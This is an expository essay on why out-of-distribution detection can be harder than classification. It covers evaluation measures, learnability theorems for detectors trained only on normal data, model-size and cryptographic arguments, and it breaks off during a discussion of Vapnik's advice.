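# Why out-of-distribution detection can be as hard as the prediction task it protects, and what follows for building detectors

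## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what does it mean to call it hard?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the examples a machine-learning model learned from. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes and normally cannot decline to answer. A cat-or-dog classifier given a photograph of an airplane will output "cat" or "dog", sometimes with high confidence. A detector rejects such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can deal with them. *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) gives typical uses, such as a nature app that should call in an expert when a user uploads an uncatalogued species, or a diagnostic tool that encounters a disease outside its training data.

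Some researchers hold that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is often harder than classification, even though a detector only has to output yes or no while a classifier may have to pick one label out of a thousand. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "OOD" and by "hard".

### ID, OOD and the kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the probability distribution that produced the training data. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from some other distribution, which the builder of the detector usually does not know in advance. The definition depends on where an input came from, so looking unusual is neither necessary nor sufficient for being OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates OOD detection from outlier detection on this ground, because a strange input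 may be a rare draw from the training distribution. An OOD input can also look ordinary. If a system was trained on handwritten zeros and is given a handwritten capital O, the image may be identical to one of a zero, in which case no detector that uses only the image can identify it as OOD.

The source of the inputs can change in two ways. A covariate shift changes how the inputs look but leaves the known labels valid, as when typed characters replace handwritten ones or cartoons replace photographs. A semantic shift introduces classes for which the classifier has no label. Researchers often divide semantic shifts by how closely the new inputs resemble the training data. For a classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, a handwritten 7 is near-OOD and a photograph of a cat is far-OOD.

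Builders usually want opposite behaviour in the two cases. Ahmed and Courville argue that a model should cope with a new camera or a different image compression, and that a detector should flag an input only when something relevant to the task has changed. What counts as relevant depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should just label the bed. The literal definition of OOD doesn't account for this. For example, researchers often train on CIFAR-10, a collection of small object photographs, and treat a second collection, Tiny ImageNet, as OOD, although both contain dogs, cats, frogs and birds. A detector that accepts a Tiny ImageNet dog is therefore marked wrong, even though the classifier could label the dog correctly. Ahmed and Courville conclude that OOD detection without a stated context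 is too broad to be meaningful. That is a strong claim, but it is hard to dispute that a builder must decide which changes matter before they can tell whether a detector works.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures

Most detectors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. One popular score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, on the theory that a classifier will be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. If higher scores mean "more normal", the detector accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. Raising the threshold makes it reject more OOD inputs, but also more in-distribution ones.

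Two measures of detector quality are most common. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, over every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a random ID input scores as more normal than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second is the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, where "positive" means "accepted as ID" (some papers define it the other way round). This is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

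The two can give very different impressions of the same detector. For example, a detector might score twenty ID inputs and five OOD inputs on a scale from 0 to 100. Eighteen of the ID inputs score above 80, one scores 45 and one scores 30. The OOD inputs score 10, 20, 50, 60 and 70.

- For AUROC, the inputs form 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The eighteen high scorers win all 90 of their pairs. The ID inputs at 45 and 30 each beat only the OOD inputs at 10 and 20, which adds four wins. The AUROC is 0.94.
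- For the false-positive rate, nineteen of the twenty ID inputs must pass, so the threshold can be no higher than 45. At 45, the OOD inputs at 50, 60 and 70 pass as well. The rate is three in five, or 60%.

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.94 and still let through 60% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs it is meant to stop. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while the false-positive rate is measured at the one threshold that keeps nearly all in-distribution (ID) inputs. Keeping a few ID examples that score like OOD inputs can require a threshold loose enough to let many OOD inputs through.

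Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If the same detector, at the same threshold, receives 9,900 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs, it rejects 5% of the ID inputs, which makes 495 false alarms, and 40 of the OOD inputs. Only about one alarm in thirteen is genuine, but the AUROC is still 0.94. Ahmed and Courville decline to use AUROC because it gives optimistic results when anomalies are scarce. They prefer a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are genuine.

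### Zeros and ones

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, give a small example of how a detector's task can be harder than the classifier's. The classifier has to label simple, low-resolution images as "0" or "1". The example assumes that a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels, can learn to do this well. This is plausible because a zero has a hole in the middle where a one has ink, so a few central pixels are enough to tell most of them apart. The detector has to separate both digits from every other possible image, including other digits and cats.

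A 10-by-10 grid of black and white pixels allows 2<sup>100</sup> possible pictures, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A tree that tests three pixels before it gives an answer leaves the other 97 free, so each endpoint of the tree covers 2<sup>97</sup> pictures. This doesn't hurt the classifier, because almost none of those pictures will appear among real zeros and ones. But the same tree would be useless as a detector, because it would accept any picture with the right three pixels, regardless of the other 97.

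How much harder the detector's job gets depends on what "every other possible image" includes in practice. If the only other images were pictures of cats and random static, counting black pixels might be enough. (Ahmed and Courville make a similar point about popular benchmarks, where low-level image statistics are enough to tell photographs of objects from noise or house numbers.) A pixel count would fail if the other images included sevens, stray letters and zeros with a piece missing.

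Amir and colleagues say only that detection "may be" substantially harder than telling the digits apart, and that it may call for a much more expressive model, meaning one that can represent a wider range of functions. They suggest a deep generative network, which learns to imitate the distribution of the data, but they do not prove that the digit detector needs one. Their theorems concern the time it takes to compute an explanation of the classifier's decision when a detector is already available.

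### Four meanings of "hard"

At least four different troubles go by the name of hardness in discussions of OOD detection.

- Missing information: the training data may not settle the question. Pictures of ordinary zeros leave open whether a zero with a slash through it is a rare zero or a foreign symbol, and a million more ordinary zeros leave it just as open.
- Sample size: the data would settle the question eventually, but only after more examples than anyone can collect. Even a million training images are a vanishing fraction of 10<sup>30</sup> possible pictures, so the detector must extrapolate almost everywhere.
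- Model size: the detector may have to be a larger or more expressive model than the classifier, even if the builder knows the right answer for every image.
- Computing time: finding the detector, or computing something with it, may take too long. The usual formal label is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most theorists doubt, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the instance.

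A result about one of these kinds of difficulty does not prove another. A rule that rejects slashed zeros could be small, testing only a few pixels, and still be impossible to learn from data that contains no slashed zeros. Conversely, if the builder has a complete list of acceptable images, no information is missing and looking up an image is quick, but the list may be astronomically long. Small models can also require a lot of computation to build. Finding the smallest decision tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, although the tree runs quickly once found.

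These meanings of "hard" are easy to confuse. Amir and colleagues at one point call OOD detection "computationally hard" and cite Fang and colleagues (2022), who studied learnability, meaning whether some algorithm can come close to the best achievable error on every problem it might face, given enough ID data. When no algorithm can, a faster computer does not help. But such a result is not about running time, so it does not prove that detection is computationally hard.

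### Where the claim comes from

Amir and colleagues write in *Hard to Explain* that "modeling the feature distribution is often harder than the original prediction task", and much of this discussion is based on that claim. The features are the components of an input, such as the pixels of an image.

Let p(x) be the density of the inputs, which describes how much probability the distribution puts around each point x, and let p(y | x) be the probability of label y given input x. A classifier needs only p(y | x), and when classifying zeros and ones, it needs only to get p(y | x) on the correct side of one half. A model of the feature distribution needs p(x) everywhere, which can't be derived from p(y | x) because two datasets can follow the same labelling rule and contain quite different inputs.

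This shows that the two tasks differ, but not that one is harder. If the inputs are strings of 100 bits and every string is equally likely, then p(x) is constant and trivial to model, while the labelling rule can be arbitrarily complex. So one could prove at most that modelling p(x) is "often" harder than predicting the labels. Detecting departures from the distribution is also a different task from modelling it. A good model of p(x) is one way to build a detector, but a detector only has to draw a boundary around the ID images, without estimating how often each one occurs.

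For support, Amir and colleagues cite *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020). The Shapley value is a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Researchers use it to divide credit for a model's output among the input features, which requires deciding what the model would output if some features were absent. One option is to average the output over the inputs that are likely given the remaining features, which makes the explanation depend on the feature distribution.

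The earlier version of the paper, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) circulated under the same title, shows how strong this dependence is. In one constructed example, the model squares one feature and ignores the other, yet the ignored feature receives half the credit because the two features take their unusual values together. When data are so sparse that each of an input's feature values is unique in the dataset, all the features get equal credit no matter what the model computes. In real data on 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used three of ten measurements, but the other seven still received credit. The amounts also changed when Sundararajan and Najmi changed how widely they averaged over similar patients.

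These are good reasons to worry about the assumed distribution, but the 2019 version does not compare the difficulty of modeling it with that of the prediction task. The abstract of the 2020 version repeats the finding that unused features can receive credit, also without a comparison of the two tasks. The diabetes study comes closest. A few hundred patients were enough to fit a weak linear model, which explained 35% of the variance, but with the same patients the credit for each feature still depended on the averaging. This could suggest that modeling the distribution takes more data than prediction does. Sundararajan and Najmi did not compare the two, however, and needing more data would not show that a detector needs a larger model. The "often harder" sentence is better read as a plausible conjecture than as an established result.

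Li and colleagues deny that OOD detection is "fundamentally difficult" and argue that current methods fail because they answer the wrong question. They say a dog should clearly be distinguishable from cars and trucks, but training a classifier only to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn the difference. Their argument is about missing information, and it does not settle how much data, how large a model or how much computing time a detector built for the right question would need.

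## Can a detector be learned from normal data alone?

Even builders who ask the question Li and colleagues consider right must answer it without examples of the inputs the detector should reject. Learning theory gives conditions under which this is possible. The difficulty here comes mostly from missing information and, later in this discussion, from sample size.

### What ordinary classification guarantees

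In a problem with two labels, a class of rules is learnable if some algorithm, given enough labelled examples, almost always outputs a rule whose error is close to the lowest in the class. The same number of examples must be enough for every distribution they might come from.

Such an algorithm exists exactly when the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, suppose each rule answers "yes" inside some interval of the number line and "no" outside it. Given two points, an interval can cover both, either one or neither. But no interval can cover the outer two of three points and miss the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

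This guarantee covers every distribution because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. If no training examples fall in some region, test inputs will rarely fall there either, so mistakes there add little to the overall error. This reasoning fails for a detector because the OOD inputs may all fall in a region with no training examples.

### The same question for detectors

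Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, carry the idea of learnability over to detection, extending the 2022 paper that Amir and colleagues cite. They pair each ID distribution with an OOD distribution. Training examples come only from the ID distribution, while a share α of the test inputs comes from the OOD one. With simple error counting, the risk of a detector is

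risk = (1 − α) × (ID error) + α × (OOD error).

The ID error is the chance that the detector rejects an ID input (or gives it the wrong label, if there are several classes). The OOD error is the chance that it accepts an OOD input.

The domain space is the set of pairs of ID and OOD distributions that the detector has to handle. Detection is learnable over a domain space if, for every pair in it, a single algorithm's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk at a known rate as the number of ID examples grows. A small example shows why no guarantee can cover all possible pairs, even though ordinary learning theory allows all distributions.

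Suppose the ID inputs are uniform on the interval [0,1] and half of the test inputs are OOD. The OOD inputs are uniform on one tenth of the interval, but the builder does not know which tenth. Someone who knew it was 0.3 to 0.4 would reject every input in that range. This would catch every OOD input but also reject a tenth of the ID inputs, so the risk would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

A fixed detector that accepts a share a of [0,1] has an ID error of 1 − a. Its OOD error depends on where the OOD inputs are, but the average over the ten possibilities is a, because the ten tenths make up the whole interval. The average risk is therefore 0.5 × (1 − a) + 0.5 × a = 0.5 for every a, so no fixed detector does better on average than a coin flip.

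More training data can't help identify the real case, because the ID distribution is the same in all ten. Ranking inputs instead of applying a threshold doesn't help either. A score that ranks the correct tenth lowest has an AUROC of 0.95, but the AUROC of any fixed score averages exactly 0.5 over the ten cases.

### Why overlap defeats every algorithm

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable over the space of all pairs, for any class of detectors that contains at least two different accept-or-reject rules. One input is enough for the proof. Suppose every ID and OOD input is the same image, the handwritten capital O that is identical to a zero. Accepting it has risk α and rejecting it has risk 1 − α, so the lowest achievable risk is the smaller of the two. That minimum is 0 when α is 0, rises to 0.5 when α is 0.5, and falls towards 0 as α approaches 1.

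An algorithm trained only on ID data receives no information about α, so its output cannot depend on α. The risk of a fixed detector is linear in α. If that risk were close to the lowest achievable value, 0, at α = 0 and α = 1, it would also be close to 0 in the middle, where no detector can have a risk below 0.5. So no such algorithm can be close to the lowest achievable risk for every α.

This argument depends heavily on α being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that some problems with overlap become learnable once α is fixed and known. For example, if the algorithm knew that α was below one half, it would accept the ambiguous circle. With the ten intervals, however, the builder knows that α is one half and still cannot beat 0.5 on average.

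In both examples, the OOD inputs lie among normal ones, so Fang and colleagues also consider pairs of distributions whose supports do not overlap. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Each such pair has a perfect detector, which accepts the ID support and rejects everything else. Detection is still unlearnable over the set of all such pairs if the detector comes from a class of rules that has finite VC dimension, contains, for each input, at least one rule that rejects it, and sets no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

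The proof uses a pattern that the class cannot produce. With intervals, suppose the ID inputs are the numbers 1 and 3, equally often, and every OOD input is 2. If OOD inputs are rare, the best interval covers all three numbers and has risk α. If they are common, the best interval covers only the 1 or only the 3 and has risk (1 − α)/2. To do well in both cases without knowing α, the algorithm would need an interval that covers 1 and 3 but not 2, and no such interval exists. A richer class, such as pairs of intervals, contains a rule for this case. But every class of finite VC dimension lacks some pattern, and the domain space contains an ID and OOD pair that matches it.

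So this second theorem is partly about how expressive the detector is. Fang and colleagues show that, for a finite set of possible inputs and a single ID class, and under mild conditions, detection is learnable over all separated pairs only if the detector's hypothesis class contains every accept-or-reject rule, except possibly the one that rejects everything.

They get a similar result for fully connected neural networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Some network architecture makes detection learnable over all separated pairs when the set of possible inputs is finite, but none does when it is infinite. The same holds for detectors that put a threshold on a network's highest class probability.

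The finite case covers all digital images, because they come from a finite set. There are 2<sup>100</sup> black and white pictures on the 10-by-10 grid alone. For a single ID class, a network that can represent every rule on them needs room for about 2<sup>100</sup> independent yes-or-no choices, far more than all the world's computers can store. So the finite case is learnable in theory but not in practice, unless the builder can rule out most of the pairs.

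### When the pairs are compatible

Detection can become learnable once some pairs of ID and OOD distributions are ruled out. Fang and colleagues consider the case where inputs lie in a bounded region and there are only finitely many possible ID distributions, as when a builder works with a handful of datasets. They prove that detection is then learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution and any chosen margin, a single detector must come within that margin of both the lowest possible ID error and the lowest possible OOD error, whichever OOD distribution accompanies it. If the condition holds, the excess risk shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so four times the data roughly halves it.

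The ten intervals violate this condition. An ID error of zero requires accepting all of [0,1], but an OOD error of zero requires rejecting one of the tenths. If the OOD inputs always fell between 2 and 3 instead, the rule "accept [0,1]" would make both errors zero.

Another positive result replaces the finite list of ID distributions with an assumption about density. The assumption is that an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs covers a known region of finite size, with a density that stays between two positive bounds. Any part of the region without ID inputs must then contain OOD inputs, and the OOD inputs cannot all concentrate at one point. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in this setting if the hypothesis class always contains a perfect detector and has a finite Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two labels.

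Both results require the builder to know something about the OOD inputs, and the builder cannot confirm this knowledge from ID data. If the builder assumes that OOD inputs will fall between 2 and 3, but they fall between 0.3 and 0.4, the builder cannot discover the mistake from the training set.

### Accept only what must be normal

Garov and Chaudhuri describe a cautious procedure that makes these assumptions explicit. It considers every pair of ID and OOD distributions in the domain space that could have produced the training data, and accepts an input only if none of the OOD distributions in those pairs could produce it. As long as the true pair is in the domain space, the procedure never accepts an OOD input, so its error depends only on how many ID inputs it rejects.

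Whether a detector can be learned from normal data alone depends on what the builder assumes. If the builder assumes only that the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, any input outside the training set might be OOD, so the detector can accept only the training examples. If the builder also knows that OOD inputs lie more than a distance τ from the ID support, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example. If the ID support is known to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the detector can accept the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.

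Disjoint supports are not enough for any other algorithm either. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this with a problem that looks almost trivial, simplified here. All OOD inputs equal the same number y between 0 and 1. The ID inputs are uniform on the rest of [0,1], except for a short gap around y. The perfect detector accepts every point in [0,1] except y. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1, because any single point can be accepted or rejected, but no rule rejects two points.

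The gap can be so short that a finite training set would probably have no points there even if there were no gap. The data then look the same wherever y is, so y could be any number outside the training set. Suppose an algorithm had risk at most λ in all these cases.

- For each y, there is a case in which every OOD input equals y. Accepting y there costs α, so the algorithm can accept y with probability at most about λ/α.
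- This holds for every point, so on average the algorithm accepts at most a share λ/α of the interval, and its ID error is at least 1 − λ/α.
- The ID error alone then contributes (1 − α)(1 − λ/α) to the risk. This cannot exceed λ, which works out to λ ≥ α(1 − α).

If half of the test inputs are OOD, a detector trained only on normal data has a risk of at least 0.25 in some case, however much data it has and however expressive it is. With labelled examples of both normal and OOD inputs, the problem is very easy, because a single OOD example reveals y. Ten random labelled test inputs would contain at least one OOD example with 99.9% probability.

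The example also refutes a conjecture from the 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues. They suggested that if the class of rules was learnable in the ordinary sense, a condition like compatibility would be enough for detection, even without a finite list of ID distributions. In the example, the class is learnable and the condition holds, but detection still fails.

### Guarantees without a fixed sample size

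Some of the other negative results weaken if the builder doesn't fix the sample size in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri call detection uniformly learnable if, for a given accuracy, the same preset number of examples is enough for every pair in the domain space. They call it non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always eventually stops and reaches the required accuracy, but the number of examples may depend on the pair.

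With the cautious procedure, an algorithm can determine when to stop without seeing any OOD inputs. The procedure's OOD error is zero by construction, so all of its error is ID error, which the algorithm can estimate from the fraction of fresh ID examples it rejects.

Garov and Chaudhuri work out which assumptions are enough for each kind of guarantee. In the table, "bounded" means that the diameter of the ID support is below a known limit.

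| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance apart | Yes | Only if bounded |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Only if bounded |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if bounded |

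The smooth case matters most for near-OOD detection, whose feasibility Fang and colleagues left open. "Smooth" means that the density can change only so fast from one point to the next (Hölder continuity), and that the builder knows the limit. If the OOD density is smooth, it has to be zero on the ID support and can rise only gradually outside it, so few OOD inputs lie very close to normal ones. The algorithm can then accept small regions around the training examples while wrongly accepting few OOD inputs. If the ID density is smooth instead, the algorithm accepts the regions where training examples are dense. In both versions the supports can touch. But the result doesn't cover near-OOD inputs that could equally well have been normal, like the capital O.

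Convexity is a weaker assumption than it looks. If nearly all of the ID probability lies on the rim of a disc, the convex hull of a finite sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at the sampled points, so it misses almost all ID inputs. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules out this extreme case, because the rim has no area. But most of the probability can still lie in a very thin ring, and no fixed sample size is enough for all such distributions.

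The analysis so far leaves out the labels of the ID classes. This is harmless when the supports are disjoint, because Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if detection and ordinary classification are both uniformly learnable, then so is the combined task of rejecting OOD inputs and labelling the rest. When the supports overlap, putting a detector in front of a classifier can lead to a higher risk than necessary. Suppose that two equally likely classes and the OOD inputs are all uniform on [0,1], and that 40% of test inputs are OOD. The best detector accepts everything, because 60% of inputs are ID, and the classifier then has to guess between the two labels. The total risk is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for rejecting everything.

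### What the guarantees cost

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem, a type of result that rules out learning when the possible cases are unrestricted. They call a set of points shattered if the domain space allows every way of dividing the points into ID and OOD. If arbitrarily large sets are shattered, and probability can move freely within the supports, detection is not uniformly learnable.

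To see why, take 30 points and randomly make 20 of them ID and the other 10 OOD. A training set of 10 examples contains at most 10 of the ID points. The detector can't distinguish the remaining ID points, of which there are at least 10, from the 10 OOD points. Rejecting all the unseen points rejects at least half of the ID inputs, and accepting them all accepts every OOD input. The risk is therefore at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2, which is again 0.25 for α = 0.5.

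Even where detection is uniformly learnable, the required number of examples can be enormous. One such detector accepts everything within a distance τ of a training example. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it works with enough data when the ID inputs lie in an n-dimensional cube of side 1. They divide the space into small cells. If a cell is no wider than τ from corner to corner, one training example in it makes the detector accept the whole cell. The training data must therefore include an example from nearly every cell that contains a noticeable share of the ID inputs.

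With cells of side 0.1, there are 10 cells in one dimension, 100 in two and 10<sup>n</sup> in n. If M is the number of cells, then (M/ε) × ln(M/δ) examples are enough to keep the risk below ε with probability 1 − δ. Setting both ε and δ to 0.05 gives these figures:

| Dimensions | Cells | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 1,100 |
| 2 | 100 | about 15,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 200,000 |
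| 10 | 10<sup>10</sup> | about 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

A 10-by-10 picture in shades of grey is a point in 100 dimensions, which means 10<sup>100</sup> cells.

These numbers are sufficient, but a better algorithm might need fewer examples. The number needed would still grow exponentially with the dimension. A unit cube in n dimensions has 2<sup>n</sup> corners, all at least 1 apart. If the assumed gap τ is less than 1, any division of the corners into ID and OOD is allowed, and the no-free-lunch argument applies. With half of the test inputs OOD, an algorithm with fewer than about 2<sup>n</sup>/3 examples has a risk of at least 0.25 on some division. In 100 dimensions, that is about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> examples.

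Real detectors work with far less data, so real data must be easier than the worst case. One likely reason is that normal images fill very little of the cube. If they occupied only 1,000 cells, about 200,000 examples would be enough in any number of dimensions, because empty cells need no examples. The builder does not know the number of occupied cells beforehand, which is the situation non-uniform learning describes. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly suggest that the data and the benchmarks have favourable properties and that practical methods may face average cases rather than the worst ones. This is plausible, but they leave it to future work, and it gives a builder no way to check whether a particular application is one of the easier cases.

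### Where classification and detection part ways

A finite VC dimension is enough for classification, but work on learning from positive examples shows that a different condition is needed there. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) notes that detection with a single in-distribution class can be viewed as learning from positive examples. An unknown rule from a known class divides the inputs into positive and negative. The algorithm receives only positive examples, but it is judged both on the negatives it accepts and on the positives it rejects.

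If the algorithm may output any rule, even one outside the class, the textbook criterion is that a class is learnable from positive examples exactly when the collection of all finite intersections of its rules has finite VC dimension. The algorithm accepts only the inputs that every rule consistent with the examples accepts, so it closely resembles Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure.

Intervals pass this test. The overlap of two intervals is another interval (or empty), so the VC dimension stays at 2, and the algorithm can output the shortest interval that contains the examples. Rules that accept one side of a straight line in the plane fail the test. Their VC dimension is 3, but their overlaps include polygons with any number of sides, whose VC dimension is infinite. These rules are therefore easy to learn from labelled examples but impossible to learn from positive ones alone, at least with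 a fixed sample size for all distributions. The single missing point causes trouble for the same reason. The rules "all of [0,1] except one point" have VC dimension 1, but their overlaps can leave out any finite set of points, so the VC dimension of the overlaps is infinite.

Restricting the distributions helps here too. Ben-David and colleagues cite Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, who show that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned from positive examples when the unknown distribution meets a mild smoothness condition. Detection is therefore harder than classification largely because detectors, unlike classifiers, often cannot be made to work for every possible distribution.

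Ben-David and colleagues prove that if the algorithm must output a rule from the original class, it can learn some classes only by using randomness. Suppose every rule that accepts all of a large region A also accepts exactly one extra point from an infinite list. The algorithm can't tell from examples in A which extra point is the right one. If it always picks the same point, it fails badly when many negative inputs fall there, but a random choice among 100 points lands on any particular one only 1% of the time.

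Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) show in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that, for one class of VC dimension 2, the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle whether a learning algorithm without randomness exists. This should not worry anyone who builds detectors, because the result requires an extremely large infinite set of possible inputs, and the set of digital inputs is finite.

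## Why can recognising normal inputs take a larger model than classifying them?

So far the builder has not known which inputs are normal. Suppose now that the builder knows this for every possible input and only has to write a model that detects the normal ones. That detector may still have to be enormous, even if a tiny model can classify the normal inputs, because it has to capture everything that separates normal inputs from the rest, while a classifier only has to capture what separates the labels. The difficulty here is model size, although the examples from cryptography also involve computing time.

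### Two leaves against a million

Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits. A string's label is its first bit, and a string is normal if it has an even number of ones (even parity). A decision tree can classify these strings by testing only the first bit. This tree has two leaves, the endpoints where a tree gives its answer.

A tree that detects odd strings must test all 20 bits on every path, which takes 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 leaves. If a path left one bit untested, flipping that bit would turn a normal string into an abnormal one without changing the tree's answer, so the tree would be wrong about one of them.

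Allowing the tree some mistakes barely helps. If the path to a leaf skips any bit, equal numbers of even and odd strings reach that leaf, so the tree can do no better than guessing there. A tree with 1,000 leaves can fully test at most 1,000 strings, about 0.1% of the total. If all strings are equally likely at test time, it misclassifies at least 49.9% of them.

The example is easy to reverse. If every string is normal and the label is the parity, the detector is a single leaf that accepts everything, but the classifier needs 1,048,576 leaves. Which task is harder therefore depends on whether the complicated structure is in the set of normal inputs or in the labelling rule.

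The example also depends on using trees. Someone who reads the bits in order can compute the parity by remembering only whether the number of ones so far is even. Amir and colleagues prove several of their results for free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can merge. Such a diagram checks the parity of 20 bits with 39 tests, one for the first bit and two for each of the others. A circuit can do it with 19 gates. So a gap in size between two trees doesn't prove a gap between two neural networks.

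### Counting the possible detectors

Some detectors have to be large whatever kind of model the builder uses, because there are far more possible supports than small circuits. Each of the 2<sup>20</sup> strings can be normal or abnormal, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible supports. In a circuit with s gates, each gate computes one of 16 functions of two signals, and each signal is either one of the 20 input bits or the output of another gate. So there are at most (16 × (20 + s)<sup>2</sup>)<sup>s</sup> such circuits. For s = 30,000 this limit is about 2<sup>1,012,000</sup>, so circuits of that size can recognise fewer than one in 2<sup>36,000</sup> of the supports.

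Nearly all supports on 20 bits need more than 30,000 gates to recognise. For 10-by-10 black and white pictures, nearly all supports need more than 10<sup>27</sup> gates. The same limits apply to neural networks, because any network that runs on a digital computer corresponds to a circuit. Even for these supports, the label can be the first bit of the input, in which case the classifier needs no gates.

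This alone is weak evidence that detection is harder, because most ways of splitting all the strings into two classes need equally large circuits. A real difference appears when normal inputs are rare, because the classifier can then give any answer on all the other inputs.

Suppose that 1,000 unrelated pictures out of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible pictures are normal. There are 2<sup>1,000</sup> ways to give them two labels, so a classifier needs about 1,000 bits of storage, or one bit per picture, to produce any labelling. A detector that accepts all 1,000 normal pictures and at most 1% of all possible pictures needs about 6,600 bits, or 6.6 bits per normal picture. This is because the chance that a particular detector accepts all of 1,000 random pictures is at most one in 100<sup>1,000</sup>. Covering every possible set of 1,000 normal pictures therefore takes at least 100<sup>1,000</sup>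 different detectors, and specifying one of them takes about 6,600 bits. A detector that never accepts an abnormal picture needs about 91 bits per normal picture.

With enough classes, the classifier can need a larger model than the detector. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs about ten bits per picture, which is more than a detector that accepts 1% of abnormal pictures needs. A detector that accepts only 0.1% needs about the same number of bits as the classifier. These figures apply only to unrelated pictures. Real photographs have a lot in common, which makes both models smaller, but we can't work out by how much from counting alone.

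### Detectors that are out of reach

Most supports are complicated, but the ones that matter in practice come from some process in the world. Cryptography gives reason to doubt that a simple process always has a simple detector.

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Let the normal inputs be the outputs of a secure generator that turns 128-bit seeds into 256-bit strings, and let the OOD inputs be random 256-bit strings. The label is again the first bit, so the classifier just reads it.

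In principle, a detector could be almost perfect by trying every seed to see whether any produces the input. The generator has at most 2<sup>128</sup> outputs among 2<sup>256</sup> strings, so a random string is almost never one of them. But at a billion billion seeds per second, the search would take about ten trillion years. Any score that a computer can calculate in a reasonable time has an AUROC very close to 0.5, because a score with a noticeably higher AUROC could be used to tell the generator's outputs from random strings.

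Detection is hard here even if the builder has the generator's source code and as many of its outputs as they like. It is also hard even though the OOD inputs are pure noise, which is usually easy to reject in the case of images. If the generator is secure against small circuits as well as fast algorithms, which is a common requirement, no detector of practical size exists.

All of this assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert on typical outputs. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

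Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, studied the related problem of how hard it is to learn a distribution over bit strings from samples. They distinguished between generator models, which turn random bits into new samples, and evaluator models, which take a string and return its probability.

For some distributions, an efficient algorithm can learn both. One example is the class of distributions in which every output bit is the parity of some hidden coin flips. The even-parity strings belong to this class because the first 19 bits are coin flips and the last is their parity. A builder who knows that the normal strings come from this class can find the rule by solving linear equations, and 30 random normal strings are enough with probability above 99.9%. The detector that needed a million leaves as a tree is therefore very easy to learn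 as a linear equation.

Kearns and colleagues also construct distributions that no efficient algorithm can learn, again assuming that one-way functions exist. The first half of each string is random, and the second half is a function of the first that depends on a secret key. Without the key, the function's values look random, even to someone who has seen many examples, so an efficient algorithm can't learn to reject strings whose second half is wrong. Someone with the key can easily reject them by recomputing the second half and comparing. So a small detector exists, unlike in the pseudorandom generator example, but there is no practical way to find it from the data.

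These distributions are artificial, and we have no reason to think that photographs contain secret keys. But the distributions show that a simple data source with simple labels does not always have a practical detector.

### Does a detector need the whole distribution?

The main reply to the expressiveness argument is that a detector needs only a boundary around normal inputs, while the "often harder" claim is about modelling their full density.

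The statistician Vladimir Vapnik similarly advised people with limited data to solve their problem directly rather than solve a more general one first, because they may have enough data for the specific problem but not for the general one. Vapnik (1999) explains in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* that the classical way to build a classifier did solve a more general problem first. It estimated the density of each class and then assigned each input to the more probable class.

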